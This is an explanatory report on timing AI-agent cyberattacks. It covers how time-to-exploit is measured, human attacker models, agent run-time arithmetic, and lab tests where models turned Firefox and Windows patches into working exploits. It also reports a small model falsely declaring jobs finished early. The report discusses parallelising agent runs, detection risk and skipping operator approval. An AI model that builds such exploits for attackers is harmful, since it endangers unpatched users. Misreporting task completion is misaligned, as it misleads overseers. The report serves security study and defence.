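# How Fast AI Agents Break Into Computer Systems: Time-to-Compromise, Elapsed Time and Defenders' Windows

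## What is timed, from access or disclosure to a working exploit

Time-to-compromise is the elapsed time between an attacker starting on a computer system and gaining a stated level of control over it. Security companies track such intervals because they show how quickly organisations have to install fixes and respond to alarms. The attacker may be a person or an AI agent, which is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, running a tool and reading the result before choosing again. Published attack times range from seconds to weeks, in large part because people measure different intervals.

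An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a scaffold, which supplies tools, memory and sometimes sub-agents that take over parts of the job. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested agents and ten professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, with the owner's permission. GPT-5 outscored half of the professionals when it ran in one scaffold, but only two of them when it ran in another. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers often cap a run by tokens as well as by hours, so a run can end before the agent finishes the job.

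### Flaws, fixes and exploits

Most of the more than a dozen definitions in *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describe a weakness in a system that someone could exploit. A patch is a change to the software that removes the weakness. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue holds one record for each publicly disclosed flaw, and organisations around the world publish the records, according to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*. A record starts out as "reserved", a number without details, and becomes "published" when the responsible organisation fills it in, according to NIST's *Vulnerability Status*.

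Writers define zero-day and N-day differently. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maintainers do not know of it, and an N-day if it is public but only some devices have patched it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, calls a flaw a zero-day if someone exploited it before a patch existed, and an n-day if the first exploitation came afterwards, according to matthewnichols (2024) in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on a Google security forum. A flaw that attackers used a week before the patch therefore stays a zero-day in Mandiant's counts, but after the patch is released it is an N-day in Anthropic's sense for every owner who has yet to install it. Anthropic's sense suits questions about speed better, because those owners remain exposed through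 the whole patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on their systems.

An attacker who knows about a flaw still needs a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain control, for instance to run the attacker's commands. Running commands this way over a network, on someone else's machine, is called remote code execution. A proof of concept only has to trigger the flaw, often by crashing the program. Xiao and colleagues graded proofs of concept and exploits differently in their tests on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. A proof of concept passed if it crashed the old version and left the patched one running, while an exploit had to read a secret from a file that the browser's protections should have kept out of reach.

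Most timed evidence comes from exercises. In a capture-the-flag contest, players solve security puzzles, each hiding a piece of text (the flag) that proves the solution. A cyber range is a practice network of many machines, built to resemble a company's or an army's. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) counted captured flags on two range platforms and machines their agent took over completely on a third. They stopped every session on one of the three platforms after 60 minutes, so the results there could not include slower successes.

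### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a catalogue of attacker behaviour that lists fifteen goals, from reconnaissance to destroying data, but six stages are enough to follow the timing of an attack.

An attack through an N-day begins when the attacker learns of the flaw from an advisory, a CVE record or the patch itself. Anyone can compare the patched version with the old one to see what changed. The attacker then builds an exploit and tests it on their own machine. They also need to find systems that they can reach and that run the vulnerable version, which they can do while still working on the exploit. Xiao and colleagues measured the time taken to build the exploit, and they point out that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take additional time.

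An attacker gains first access when the exploit works on somebody's real system, but this access is often limited. MITRE notes that intruders can often enter and explore a network without special privileges but need higher permissions to reach their objectives. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives examples ranging from user accounts with some administrator-like rights to full control of a machine. On Microsoft Windows networks, the account attackers most want is the domain administrator account, which controls the users and computers of the whole network. Attackers can spread to other machines, which is called lateral movement, before or after they gain these higher permissions. Theft or sabotage usually follows.

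Many intrusions skip the early stages. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an exploit and 11% with a deceptive phone call. An attacker who persuades a help desk to give out a password does not need to build an exploit, so the time from a flaw's disclosure is irrelevant to that intrusion, though the time from first access still matters.

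### Starts and ends

Each stage offers a place to start or stop a clock, and the events before the attack offer several more.

| Clock | Event | What has happened | Effect on the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fix committed | The repair appears in the public source code | Adds any days before users can install it |
| Start | Patch released | Users can install the repair | Turns negative if attacks came first |
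| Start | CVE published | The record's details become public | Varies with how promptly someone files the record |
| Start | Attacker begins work | A person or agent takes up the task | Leaves out the delay before anyone took an interest |
| Start | First access | The attacker is inside one system | Leaves out all the preparation |
| End | Crash | A proof of concept triggers the flaw | Control may be hours away, or out of reach |
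| End | Working exploit | The code gains control, perhaps only on a test machine | There may be no victim yet |
| End | First attempt seen | Someone's sensors record an attack | Depends on who was watching; the attempt may have failed |
| End | First success | The attacker gets into a real system | Victims may notice late or never |
| End | Administrator control | The attacker has full rights | One machine and a whole network are very different prizes |

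Starting points that sound similar can be weeks apart. For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median gap between the public fix and the release was 19 days. Fixes often precede disclosure too, as they did in 268 of the 312 cases (86%) traced in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024). CVE records can also lag, and the CVE Program uses the term "Reserved but Public" for a flaw that people already mention in public while its record is still blank. The US National Vulnerability Database, which takes its records from the CVE list, is slower still, with an average wait of 15 days for an entry, according to the security company Tenable.

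Mandiant counts from the release of the patch. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes the measure as the average time to exploit a flaw "before or after a patch is released". Kutscher reports a mean of minus seven days for 2025, which means that attackers were, on average, already using these flaws a week before the patch came out. The figure does not measure how long anyone took to build an exploit. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the same trend, subtracts the national database's publication date from the date of the earliest record of an exploit and labels every negative result a zero-day. If the database entry appeared 15 days after the vendor's patch and an attack came ten days after the patch, the result would be minus five days, and the site would class the flaw as a zero-day even though users had had the patch for ten days.

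Defining the end of the interval is as difficult as defining the start. Jericho (2026), who works on a commercial vulnerability database, found in the critique *Zero Day Clock* that the site it examines defined time-to-exploit in two ways. On one page the interval ended at confirmed exploitation, and on another it ended when a confirmed exploit became available. An exploit can be available for months without anyone using it. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, ends the interval when CISA adds a flaw to its list of flaws under known attack, so its figure also includes the time CISA took to learn of the attacks and list the flaw.

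Other measures start once the attacker is inside the network. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) defines breakout time as the time from first access to movement onto another system. Mandiant also times the hand-off from the group that breaks in to a second group that carries out the extortion.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a framework of nine dates in the life of a flaw, from its introduction into the code to the day an organisation installs the fix. The framework uses four of the 36 possible intervals between these dates. Its designers tested it on flaws whose dates they knew first-hand, and noted that vendors seldom publish such dates. Public statistics therefore rest on whichever dates are available, and these hardly ever include the day the attacker began work.

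### One attack, eight figures

The following attack on a mail server is invented. On Monday 1 June at 09:00 the server's developers commit a security fix to its public source code. They release the patch on Thursday 11 June at 09:00, and the CVE record appears on Friday 12 June at 09:00. On Monday 15 June at 09:00 an attacker reads the advisory and gives an agent the task. The agent has produced a crash by 09:40 and has a working exploit by 13:00. It waits an hour for its operator to approve the next step, then lists exposed servers. At 15:10 it tries the first server and fails because the owner has patched it. At 15:20 it gets into the second, and at 15:32 it has domain administrator rights there. The national vulnerability database lists the flaw on Monday 22 June at 09:00.

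| Start | End | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| First access | Domain administrator | 12 minutes |
| Attacker begins work | Crash | 40 minutes |
| Attacker begins work | Working exploit | 4 hours |
| Attacker begins work | Domain administrator | 6 hours 32 minutes |
| CVE published | First attempt | 3 days 6 hours |
| Patch released | First success | 4 days 6 hours |
| Fix committed | First success | 14 days 6 hours |
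| Database entry | First success | minus 6 days 18 hours |

All eight figures are correct, and a headline could use any of them, but the agent's speed affects them very differently. Suppose a better model builds the exploit in 24 minutes instead of four hours, and nothing else changes. The interval from patch to first success shrinks by only about 3.5%, because most of it was a long weekend in which the attacker had not yet looked at the flaw. It would shrink far more if the attacker had started on Thursday with the old model. So a fall in the disclosure-based figures, or the lack of one, is weak evidence of whether agents have become faster at building exploits.

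Times in real campaigns show the same spread. In August 2026, the monitoring company GreyNoise traced a campaign in which the attacker used AI agents. At one school, the attacker went from first access to domain administrator in seven minutes. The attacker reached the first real victim just under four hours after starting from an empty workspace, and four days after the vendor's advisory.

### Working time and calendar time

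Working time counts only the hours spent on the task, whereas elapsed time (called calendar time when it runs to days) counts everything between start and end, including when a person is asleep, in meetings or at lunch while a scan runs. Agents have idle time too. The one in the invented example above took 6 hours 32 minutes to take over the network, including an hour waiting for a human. When several agents work in parallel, their combined working time can exceed the elapsed time.

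Suppose a skilled tester builds the same exploit in 20 working hours. Working eight hours a day from 09:00 on the same Monday, she finishes at 13:00 on Wednesday, 52 hours after she began. The agent took four hours without a break, so it was five times as fast in working time and thirteen times as fast in elapsed time. The first ratio is useful for comparing labour costs, and the second is useful to someone racing to install a patch. Comparing her 20 hours with the agent's crash at 40 minutes would give a ratio of thirty, but that ratio is useless because the agent did not yet have a working exploit.

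In their test on a university network, Lin and colleagues asked the professionals for at least ten working hours, spread over up to four days of access. They ran their own agents for 16 hours but scored only the first ten. This is a reasonable way to compare output per hour of work, but it hides differences in elapsed time. An agent finished its ten scored hours on the day it started, while a person could still be working on the fourth day. Human working time was also hard to measure. The researchers estimated it from typing, and some participants started scans and came back later for the results. The starting points did not quite match either, because the top-scoring professional had done a good deal of reconnaissance before receiving the machine on which the test formally began.

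METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from an independent evaluation group, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human experts take. A four-hour horizon means that the agent should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. This widely quoted figure measures difficulty or, as METR (2026) also puts it, how much serial human labour the agent can replace, but it is easy to misread as the time the agent takes. The agent is typically several times faster than the human on tasks it completes, but METR does not publish run times because they vary so much with the company serving the model and with the set-up.

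METR's human times and the agent times reported by Xiao and colleagues are also summarised differently. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to work as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. These people are new to each task, and METR thinks its figures probably overstate the time an expert would need. Xiao and colleagues report the fastest of three runs for each flaw. For a full exploit, they add the fastest time to a crash and the fastest time from the crash to control. Their clock starts when the agent receives the task, and in the Windows tests it excludes about two hours of automated preparation of the program files. Dividing a METR-style human time by one of these agent times would compare a typical newcomer with the best of three attempts, which would overstate the agent's relative speed even if both clocks started and stopped at the same events.

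## One agent's pace and total elapsed time

Researchers were estimating time-to-compromise long before AI agents existed. Their models break down how a human attacker spends time, which is useful here because an agent speeds up some of that work far more than the rest.

### Models of human attackers

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from experiments in which people attacked a computer system. In the experiment the paper describes, the attackers were undergraduates, and the researchers recorded their activity continuously. Jonsson and Olovsson proposed that attackers go through three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare and mostly luck. In the standard phase, attackers work through known methods and succeed much more often. Once those methods run out, they have to invent new ones, and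 success becomes rare again. During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breach in the next hour was the same whether the last one had come ten minutes or ten hours earlier.

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, needed a number for a risk assessment of an industrial control system. They distinguished attackers by what they have at hand. Someone who already owns an exploit that fits the machine needs one working day, whatever their skill. Someone who knows of flaws but has no exploit needs 5.8 days for each flaw they try. Someone who can use none of the known flaws has to wait for a new one or find it. The chance that the attacker already owns a fitting exploit is

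$$P_1 = 1 - e^{-vm/k}$$

where $v$ is the number of known flaws on the machine, $m$ is the number of exploits the attacker owns (50 for a novice, 450 for an expert) and $k$ is the number of flaws in a public database, then 9,447.

An expert in this model can exploit any known flaw, so the estimated time to compromise is $P_1 \times 1 + (1 - P_1) \times 5.8$ days. The most exposed machine in the case study had 19 flaws, which makes $P_1$ about 0.6 and the estimate 2.9 days. If a machine has no known flaws, the expert waits about 15 days for the next one to be found and then 5.8 days for an exploit.

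| Attacker | 19 known flaws | 11 known flaws | No known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 days | 79.1 days | 193.4 days |
| Beginner | 13.2 days | 15.2 days | 92.0 days |
| Intermediate | 6.5 days | 7.6 days | 45.9 days |
| Expert | 2.9 days | 3.8 days | 21.0 days |

These figures rest on thin evidence, as McQueen and colleagues acknowledged. They chose the one-day figure "somewhat arbitrarily", took the share of flaws that each skill level can exploit from one expert's judgement of 20 flaws, and did not validate the results. The 5.8 days came from a Symantec report on how long exploit code took to appear after a flaw's announcement, so it includes time when nobody was working on an exploit. The model also assumes a single attacker who tries one flaw at a time. It is still relevant to agents because it separates the time to write an exploit from the time to use one. If the 5.8 days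 fell to zero, the estimate for an expert attacker on the 19-flaw machine would fall only from 2.9 days to 0.6, since the day for using a ready-made exploit would remain. Others have since revised the model. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* addresses mathematical and methodological shortcomings, and *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*, by Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, adapts it to industrial equipment.

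Hannes Holm (2014), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, analysed the intrusions detected on a set of more than 260,000 computers over almost three years, without assuming anything about attackers' skill. The times between intrusions fitted a log-normal distribution, which allows for some very long gaps, better than an exponential one, and the gaps tended to shrink after each successful intrusion. But these intervals include time when nobody was attacking the machine, so a long gap does not necessarily mean that an attacker was slow.

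### The time of one run

An agent's logs record each step with a time stamp, so its elapsed time is easier to take apart than a person's. It is the sum, over all steps, of the time the model spends writing, the time the tools take and any waiting:

$$T = \sum_i \left( \frac{n_i}{g} + u_i + w_i \right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens the model writes in step $i$, $g$ is its generation speed in tokens per second, $u_i$ is the tool time and $w_i$ is the time spent waiting, for example for a person's approval. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses a similar sum, plus a term for the delay before the model's first token.

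Suppose an agent needs 200 steps and never has to wait. In each step, it writes 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second and then spends 20 seconds on tools. A step takes 10 + 20 = 30 seconds, so the run takes 100 minutes. A model that writes twice as fast would cut the step to 25 seconds and the run to 83 minutes, saving only a sixth of the time. Even if the model wrote instantly, the tools would still take 67 minutes.

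These round numbers are close to those measured for coding agents in real use. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The average step had about 520 output tokens, 11.5 seconds of model time and 16.8 seconds of tool time, so 200 average steps would take about 94 minutes. The median step was much shorter, with 214 output tokens and 0.1 seconds of tool time. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of tool time, so the length of a run depends heavily on how many slow calls it contains.

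The median generation speed in these logs was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex. Both figures include the delay before the first token, which Zhu and colleagues put at about 3.1 seconds a step for Codex. Over 200 steps, that delay adds up to about ten minutes. Codex also slowed as its input grew. It generated about 43 tokens a second when the input was around 12,000 to 23,000 tokens, but only about 29 when the input was near 185,000. An agent that accumulates notes and tool results will therefore tend to slow down during a long run.

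Newer models are somewhat faster. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times the standard speed. *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed* lists 78.1 tokens a second for the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in August 2026. These speeds may leave out the initial delay, so they aren't strictly comparable with the developers' logs. An agent that wrote 2.5 times as fast would finish the 100-minute run 20 minutes sooner.

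How much a model writes can affect elapsed time as much as how fast it writes. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting led Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* with a score of 65 and took 41.5 minutes per task. Another entry scored 62 and took 14.1 minutes, so an attacker in a hurry might well prefer it.

The share of a run's time spent on tools varies widely between studies. In the developers' logs, tools took about 60% of the time between a request and its answer. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, found that tools took only 2–29% of the time and the model took 71–98%. They ran two mid-sized open-weight models on their own server with benchmark tasks, which probably involve fewer very long jobs than a developer's working week.

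Other measurements fall between these or outside them, depending on the task:

- *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) puts tools at 13–48% of elapsed time, with up to 9% more for the scaffold's own processing.
- *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) puts local tools at 39% for coding and 62% for answering questions from stored documents.
- *AgentCgroup* (2026) also counts the start-up of the agent and its isolated workspace, which took 31–48% of the time. The model took 40–45%. In a run of several hours, start-up would matter much less.

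Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten applications with the same instruments in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. In five of them, tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model, including over 70% of the time for an agent that operated a desktop computer and 90% for one that ran machine-learning experiments. They also point out that the same application can look limited by either the model or the tools, depending on which is slow. This probably explains a good part of the disagreement between the studies.

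In attacks, tools may take up most of the elapsed time. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) tested four models 100 times each against a practice server with three deliberately vulnerable services. The model's median share of the elapsed time was 4.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 11.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 18.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 31.1% for a small model running locally. Much of the rest went to one kind of slow operation, which the scaffold cut off after five minutes. In a typical Gemini run, an infinitely fast model would have saved less than 5% of the time. All four models were small or old by late 2026, and the flaws were simple. A current model that reasons at length before each step would take a larger share of the time.

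### Repeated and parallel attempts

Real agents sometimes fail, although this section has so far assumed that the agent always succeeds. In Erdem's test, the small local model broke into all three services in 25 of its 100 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 85.

If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, an attacker who repeats full-length runs one after another needs $1/p$ runs on average. With the 25% success rate and 100-minute runs from before, that is four runs, or 400 minutes. One in ten attackers would still have failed after eight runs, which take more than 13 hours. These figures assume that a failed run takes as long as a successful one. The wait is shorter if failures end early, and may be much longer if the agent can get stuck with no time limit.

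The attacker can also start several runs at once. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

since $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all of them fail. With eight runs, $0.75^8$ is about 0.10, so the attacker has a 90% chance of success within 100 minutes. Getting the same odds in series could take up to 800 minutes. The speed costs money, though not eight times as much. A serial attacker who stops at the first success, and gives up after eight failures, pays for 3.6 runs on average, while the parallel attacker pays for all eight. So for a bit more than twice the price, the attacker gets the same odds in an eighth of the maximum time.

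The formula doesn't hold when runs fail for the same reason. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on half of all targets, and never on the other half, because those need an idea the model does not come up with. A single run on a random target still succeeds 25% of the time, but extra runs help much less than the formula predicts.

| Runs side by side | Success if runs are independent | Success if half the targets are out of reach |
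|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 38% |
| 4 | 68% | 47% |
| 8 | 90% | 50% |
| 16 | 99% | 50% |

Distinguishing these two cases requires repeated runs on the same target, like Erdem's, because either case could produce the same average success rate across many targets. Erdem's results also show how runs can share a cause of failure. The small local model ended 52 of its 100 runs by declaring the job finished too early, a tendency that every copy of the model has. And 39 of the 100 Claude runs ended early or lost steps because Anthropic's service was overloaded. Those runs took place one after another over about seven hours. Eight runs started together during an overload could all have failed. Using models from different companies would make failures less correlated, but it wouldn't help with a target that none of the models can break into.

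Parallel agents also slow each other down when they share hardware. On the server that Yuan and colleagues used, each agent generated about 30 tokens a second when up to 15 agents ran at once, 17 with up to 20, and 10 with up to 25. The main reason was that the server ran short of memory, so it had to discard its stored work on each agent's earlier text and redo it at the next step. If each step took 500 tokens and 20 seconds of tool use, going from 15 agents to 25 would lengthen a 200-step run from about two hours to nearly four. An attacker can avoid this slowdown by renting more machines.

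### Work that cannot be split

Eight complete runs side by side improve the odds, but each of them still takes 100 minutes. To shorten a single run, agents have to divide its steps among themselves, as the sub-agents of the ARTEMIS scaffold did in the university network test by Lin and colleagues. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the limit. If a fraction $f$ of the work can be shared equally among $N$ workers, the job gets faster by a factor of

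$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/N}$$

Suppose 60 of the 100 minutes go to examining many machines, which sub-agents can do in parallel, and the other 40 go to steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. Ten sub-agents would finish in 40 + 6 = 46 minutes, and a thousand would still need slightly more than 40. Those 40 minutes are the attack's serial latency, which an attacker can reduce only by making the steps faster or using fewer of them.

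The same law explains why the faster model saved so little time earlier. Writing took a third of the run, so doubling its speed ($f = 1/3$, $N = 2$) makes the whole run only 1.2 times as fast. Chang and colleagues also conclude from their measurements that speeding up only the model brings diminishing returns when tools take up most of the run.

The model's decision speed matters more when an attack involves many quick decisions in a row and the tools respond almost immediately. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took 1.5 to 3 seconds per decision, which allows 20 to 40 decisions a minute. A small specialised model that needs 33 milliseconds per decision could make 1,800. The small model's speed comes from its documentation and applies to other tasks on other hardware, so it gives a rough idea of the possible gain,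 not a reliable prediction. Faster decisions also would not shorten a five-minute scan.

### Published times and real attacks

Testers often run a task several times and report the fastest run, as Xiao and colleagues did in Anthropic's patch tests. How much this shortens the published time depends on how widely the runs vary. If run times are spread evenly between 60 and 140 minutes, the average run takes 100 minutes and the fastest of three averages 80 minutes. If run times also average 100 minutes but follow the exponential distribution that Jonsson and Olovsson found for times between breaches, the fastest of three averages 33 minutes.

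Adding up the fastest time for each stage, taken from different runs, shortens the figure further. For example, three runs might take 30, 60 and 50 minutes to reach a crash, and then 90, 40 and 70 minutes to turn it into a working exploit. The runs total 120, 100 and 120 minutes, but the fastest times for the two stages add up to 70 minutes, which no run achieved. An attacker running three agents could still get close to 70 minutes by giving the first crash to all three and using whichever exploit is finished first. Such a sum therefore describes the elapsed time for an attacker with three agents, not the pace of one agent.

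Leaving out failed runs can distort the reported time more than picking the fastest run. If each run takes 100 minutes and 25% succeed, a tester who times only the successes reports 100 minutes, but a single agent that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 400 minutes on average.

Data stored from earlier runs can also make an agent look faster than it is. Erdem reports that the first successful exploit came about 15 to 30 seconds into a run. In 398 of the 400 runs, however, a scanning tool reused results from an earlier run, which saved an estimated 5 to 30 seconds. An attacker new to the server might have needed up to twice as long. Dividing the length of each model's test period by its 100 runs gives roughly 3 to 13 minutes for a whole run, including pauses.

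Real attacks also involve delays that tests usually leave out, such as waiting for people. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, 92% of the elapsed time was spent waiting for the developer, mostly because a few sessions stayed open for hours or days. With each wait capped at an hour, the share is still 64%. The median wait was 1.4 minutes and the average was 47 minutes. If an operator had to approve every tenth step of the 200-step run, 20 median waits would add 28 minutes, and 20 average ones would add more than 15 hours. An operator who lets the agent act without approval avoids these waits but gives up the chance to catch its mistakes.

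Companies that serve models also limit how much each customer can use at once. If a limit lets only four of the eight parallel runs proceed at a time, the 100 minutes become 200. Slow scans add more time, since a single five-minute timeout takes as long as ten ordinary steps in the worked example. In Erdem's test, GPT-4o-mini's 100 runs took about 21 hours, compared with 5.5 for the local model, partly because GPT-4o-mini took more steps and its scans repeatedly timed out.

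The effect of having to stay hidden is harder to quantify. CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), a statistical model from a US research organisation, suggests that a successful intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender is at detecting. If an agent pauses for two minutes after each of its 200 steps to attract less attention, a 100-minute run takes more than eight hours. Slowing down is also risky, because, as Recorded Future's *The 4th in the 5th* points out, anything intruders do after a compromise can lead to their discovery, "including doing nothing".

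Running more attempts in parallel raises the chance of detection by the same formula as the chance of success. If each run against a live network has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, and the alarms are independent, eight runs have a 57% chance of setting off at least one. Building and testing an exploit on the attacker's own machine carries no such risk, so extra agents save the most time for the least risk of detection at that stage.

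## Laboratory tests of turning patches into exploits

Turning a published fix into a working exploit is probably the easiest part of an attack to time, because it happens on the attacker's own machine and a program can check the result. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic published the most detailed set of times in June 2026. Groups outside Anthropic have since run similar tests with newer models, and some gave the agent a harder task.

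### Anthropic's tests on Firefox

The first half of the study used 18 security patches that Mozilla shipped in February and March 2026 for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Firefox updates itself in the background, so it is close to the best case for defenders. If attackers can exploit a flaw in Firefox before its patch reaches users, they can probably do the same with most other software.

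The agent worked in a Linux environment with a command line and a text editor but no internet access. It received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the engine with and without the fix. The researchers withheld the advisory and the original bug report. They also removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the fix, because such a test can show how to trigger the flaw.

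Six Claude models each had three attempts at every patch, with a limit of three million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, produced a proof of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws. It produced the first in about 12 minutes and the thirteenth within 40 minutes, but the last took roughly three hours. Opus 4.8 produced 11 in about 80 minutes, and the older Opus 4.5 produced only two.

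In the next stage, each model received its own fastest proof of concept for a flaw and had three attempts to turn it into a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded with eight flaws. Including the time to the crash, its first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none. The models differed far more in exploits than in crashes. Opus 4.8 had almost 80% as many crashes as Mythos Preview but a quarter as many exploits.

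Three attempts are too few to measure reliability, so Xiao and colleagues also gave the three best models 50 attempts to trigger a crash with each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one. An agent that fails 6% of the time has less than a one-in-20 chance of 50 straight successes, so an attacker with Mythos Preview could more or less count on a single run to trigger a crash with any of those seven flaws. The researchers did not repeat this test for exploits, where failures are probably much more common.

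### Windows without the source code

The second half of the study used 21 flaws from January and February 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. All of them let someone with an ordinary account gain higher privileges. Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code, so an attacker has to work from the compiled program files. The training data of every tested model ended before January 2026, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

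The agent received the old and new program files, Microsoft's short advisory, automatically reconstructed source code for the old version, and a function-by-function comparison of the two versions. It tested its work on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version. The researchers set this machine to crash as soon as a memory error occurred, which gave the agent a clearer signal than an ordinary Windows computer would. They re-ran each submission on a fresh machine, and a language model checked for cheating.

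Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 took less than six hours. Opus 4.8 triggered 15, while Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13 each. Only Mythos Preview gained full control of the machine. It did so with eight flaws, all within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek. Opus 4.8 assembled most of the necessary pieces in several attempts but never combined them.

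Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of these. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings may need to change, since Microsoft calibrated them to human researchers. The crashes are weak evidence for this, because a flaw that is easy to trigger can still be very hard to exploit. Stronger evidence comes from a single case in which Mythos Preview gained full control through a flaw in Microsoft's lowest category, "Exploitation Unlikely".

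The Windows times leave out two hours of automated preparation. That was the total for all the files, or about six minutes per flaw if the work was evenly spread. Adding six minutes would raise the time to the first crash from 31 minutes to about 37, and would barely change the 18 hours.

### What the totals count

In the result of eight exploits in 12 hours, each flaw was timed separately, using the fastest of its three attempts. The 12 hours are the time for the slowest of the eight flaws, so the result does not mean one exploit every hour and a half. They equal elapsed time only if the attacker works on all the flaws at once. With three attempts per flaw, this means starting 54 agents at once for Firefox and 63 for Windows.

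An attacker with one agent would need much longer. Mythos Preview's 14 crashes on Firefox took at least 12 minutes each. Thirteen of them took at most 40 minutes, and the other took three hours. Run one after another, they would take between 5.6 and 11.2 hours in total, and the eight exploits would take between 19 and 85 hours. Even these ranges understate the time needed, because they assume the luckiest attempt at every flaw and no time lost on flaws that the agent never exploited.

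An attacker with some money could run dozens of agents (the Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each), so the figures for agents running in parallel are realistic for some attackers. But Anthropic overstates its results when it concludes that a lone operator can now turn a month of patches into working exploits "in a single afternoon". The crashes took an afternoon, but the exploits took 12 hours on Firefox and 18 on Windows, and most of the flaws in both sets yielded no exploit.

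Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview had its first Firefox exploit within an hour of Mozilla issuing the patch, 18 days before the fixed version came out. That timing is a projection, because the study included only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. To match it, a real attacker would have to notice the fix at once, recognise it as a security fix and put an agent to work immediately.

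The researchers also tested exploits on only part of a browser, a standalone version of the JavaScript engine, which made checking simple and reliable. The engine is the usual way into a browser, but an attacker who wants files from a visitor's computer must get past the further protections Firefox puts around it.

### An attack on the whole browser

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI that removed several of these simplifications. The agent ran on GLM 5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026 and that anyone can download. It had to build a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. The targets were the six complete Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the agent could use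 only information that was public on each release date.

The agent also had to find the right patches itself. Mozilla describes security fixes in its public source code as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the full study. After initially being told to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, the agent picked out the relevant changes and planned the attack without further help.

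GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Each attempt had a limit of 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. Mythos Preview's slowest exploit on the Firefox engine also took about 12 hours, but GLM 5.3 had to do much more in that time. GLM 5.3 also had an easier choice of flaws, because it could search all the pending fixes for a suitable one, whereas Mythos Preview had to work on each patch that the researchers assigned. Searching for a suitable flaw is closer to what an attacker does, because an attacker needs only one way into the browser.

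For the most recent versions, the agent needed an unpublished flaw in addition to the public patches. KIberblick says the model rediscovered this flaw in every attempt. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 after Epoch reported it, and Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. So the test probably overstates how quickly GLM 5.3 could attack the current Firefox. The 12 hours also exclude the researchers' preparation, which included building a realistic offline environment and a lot of preliminary testing.

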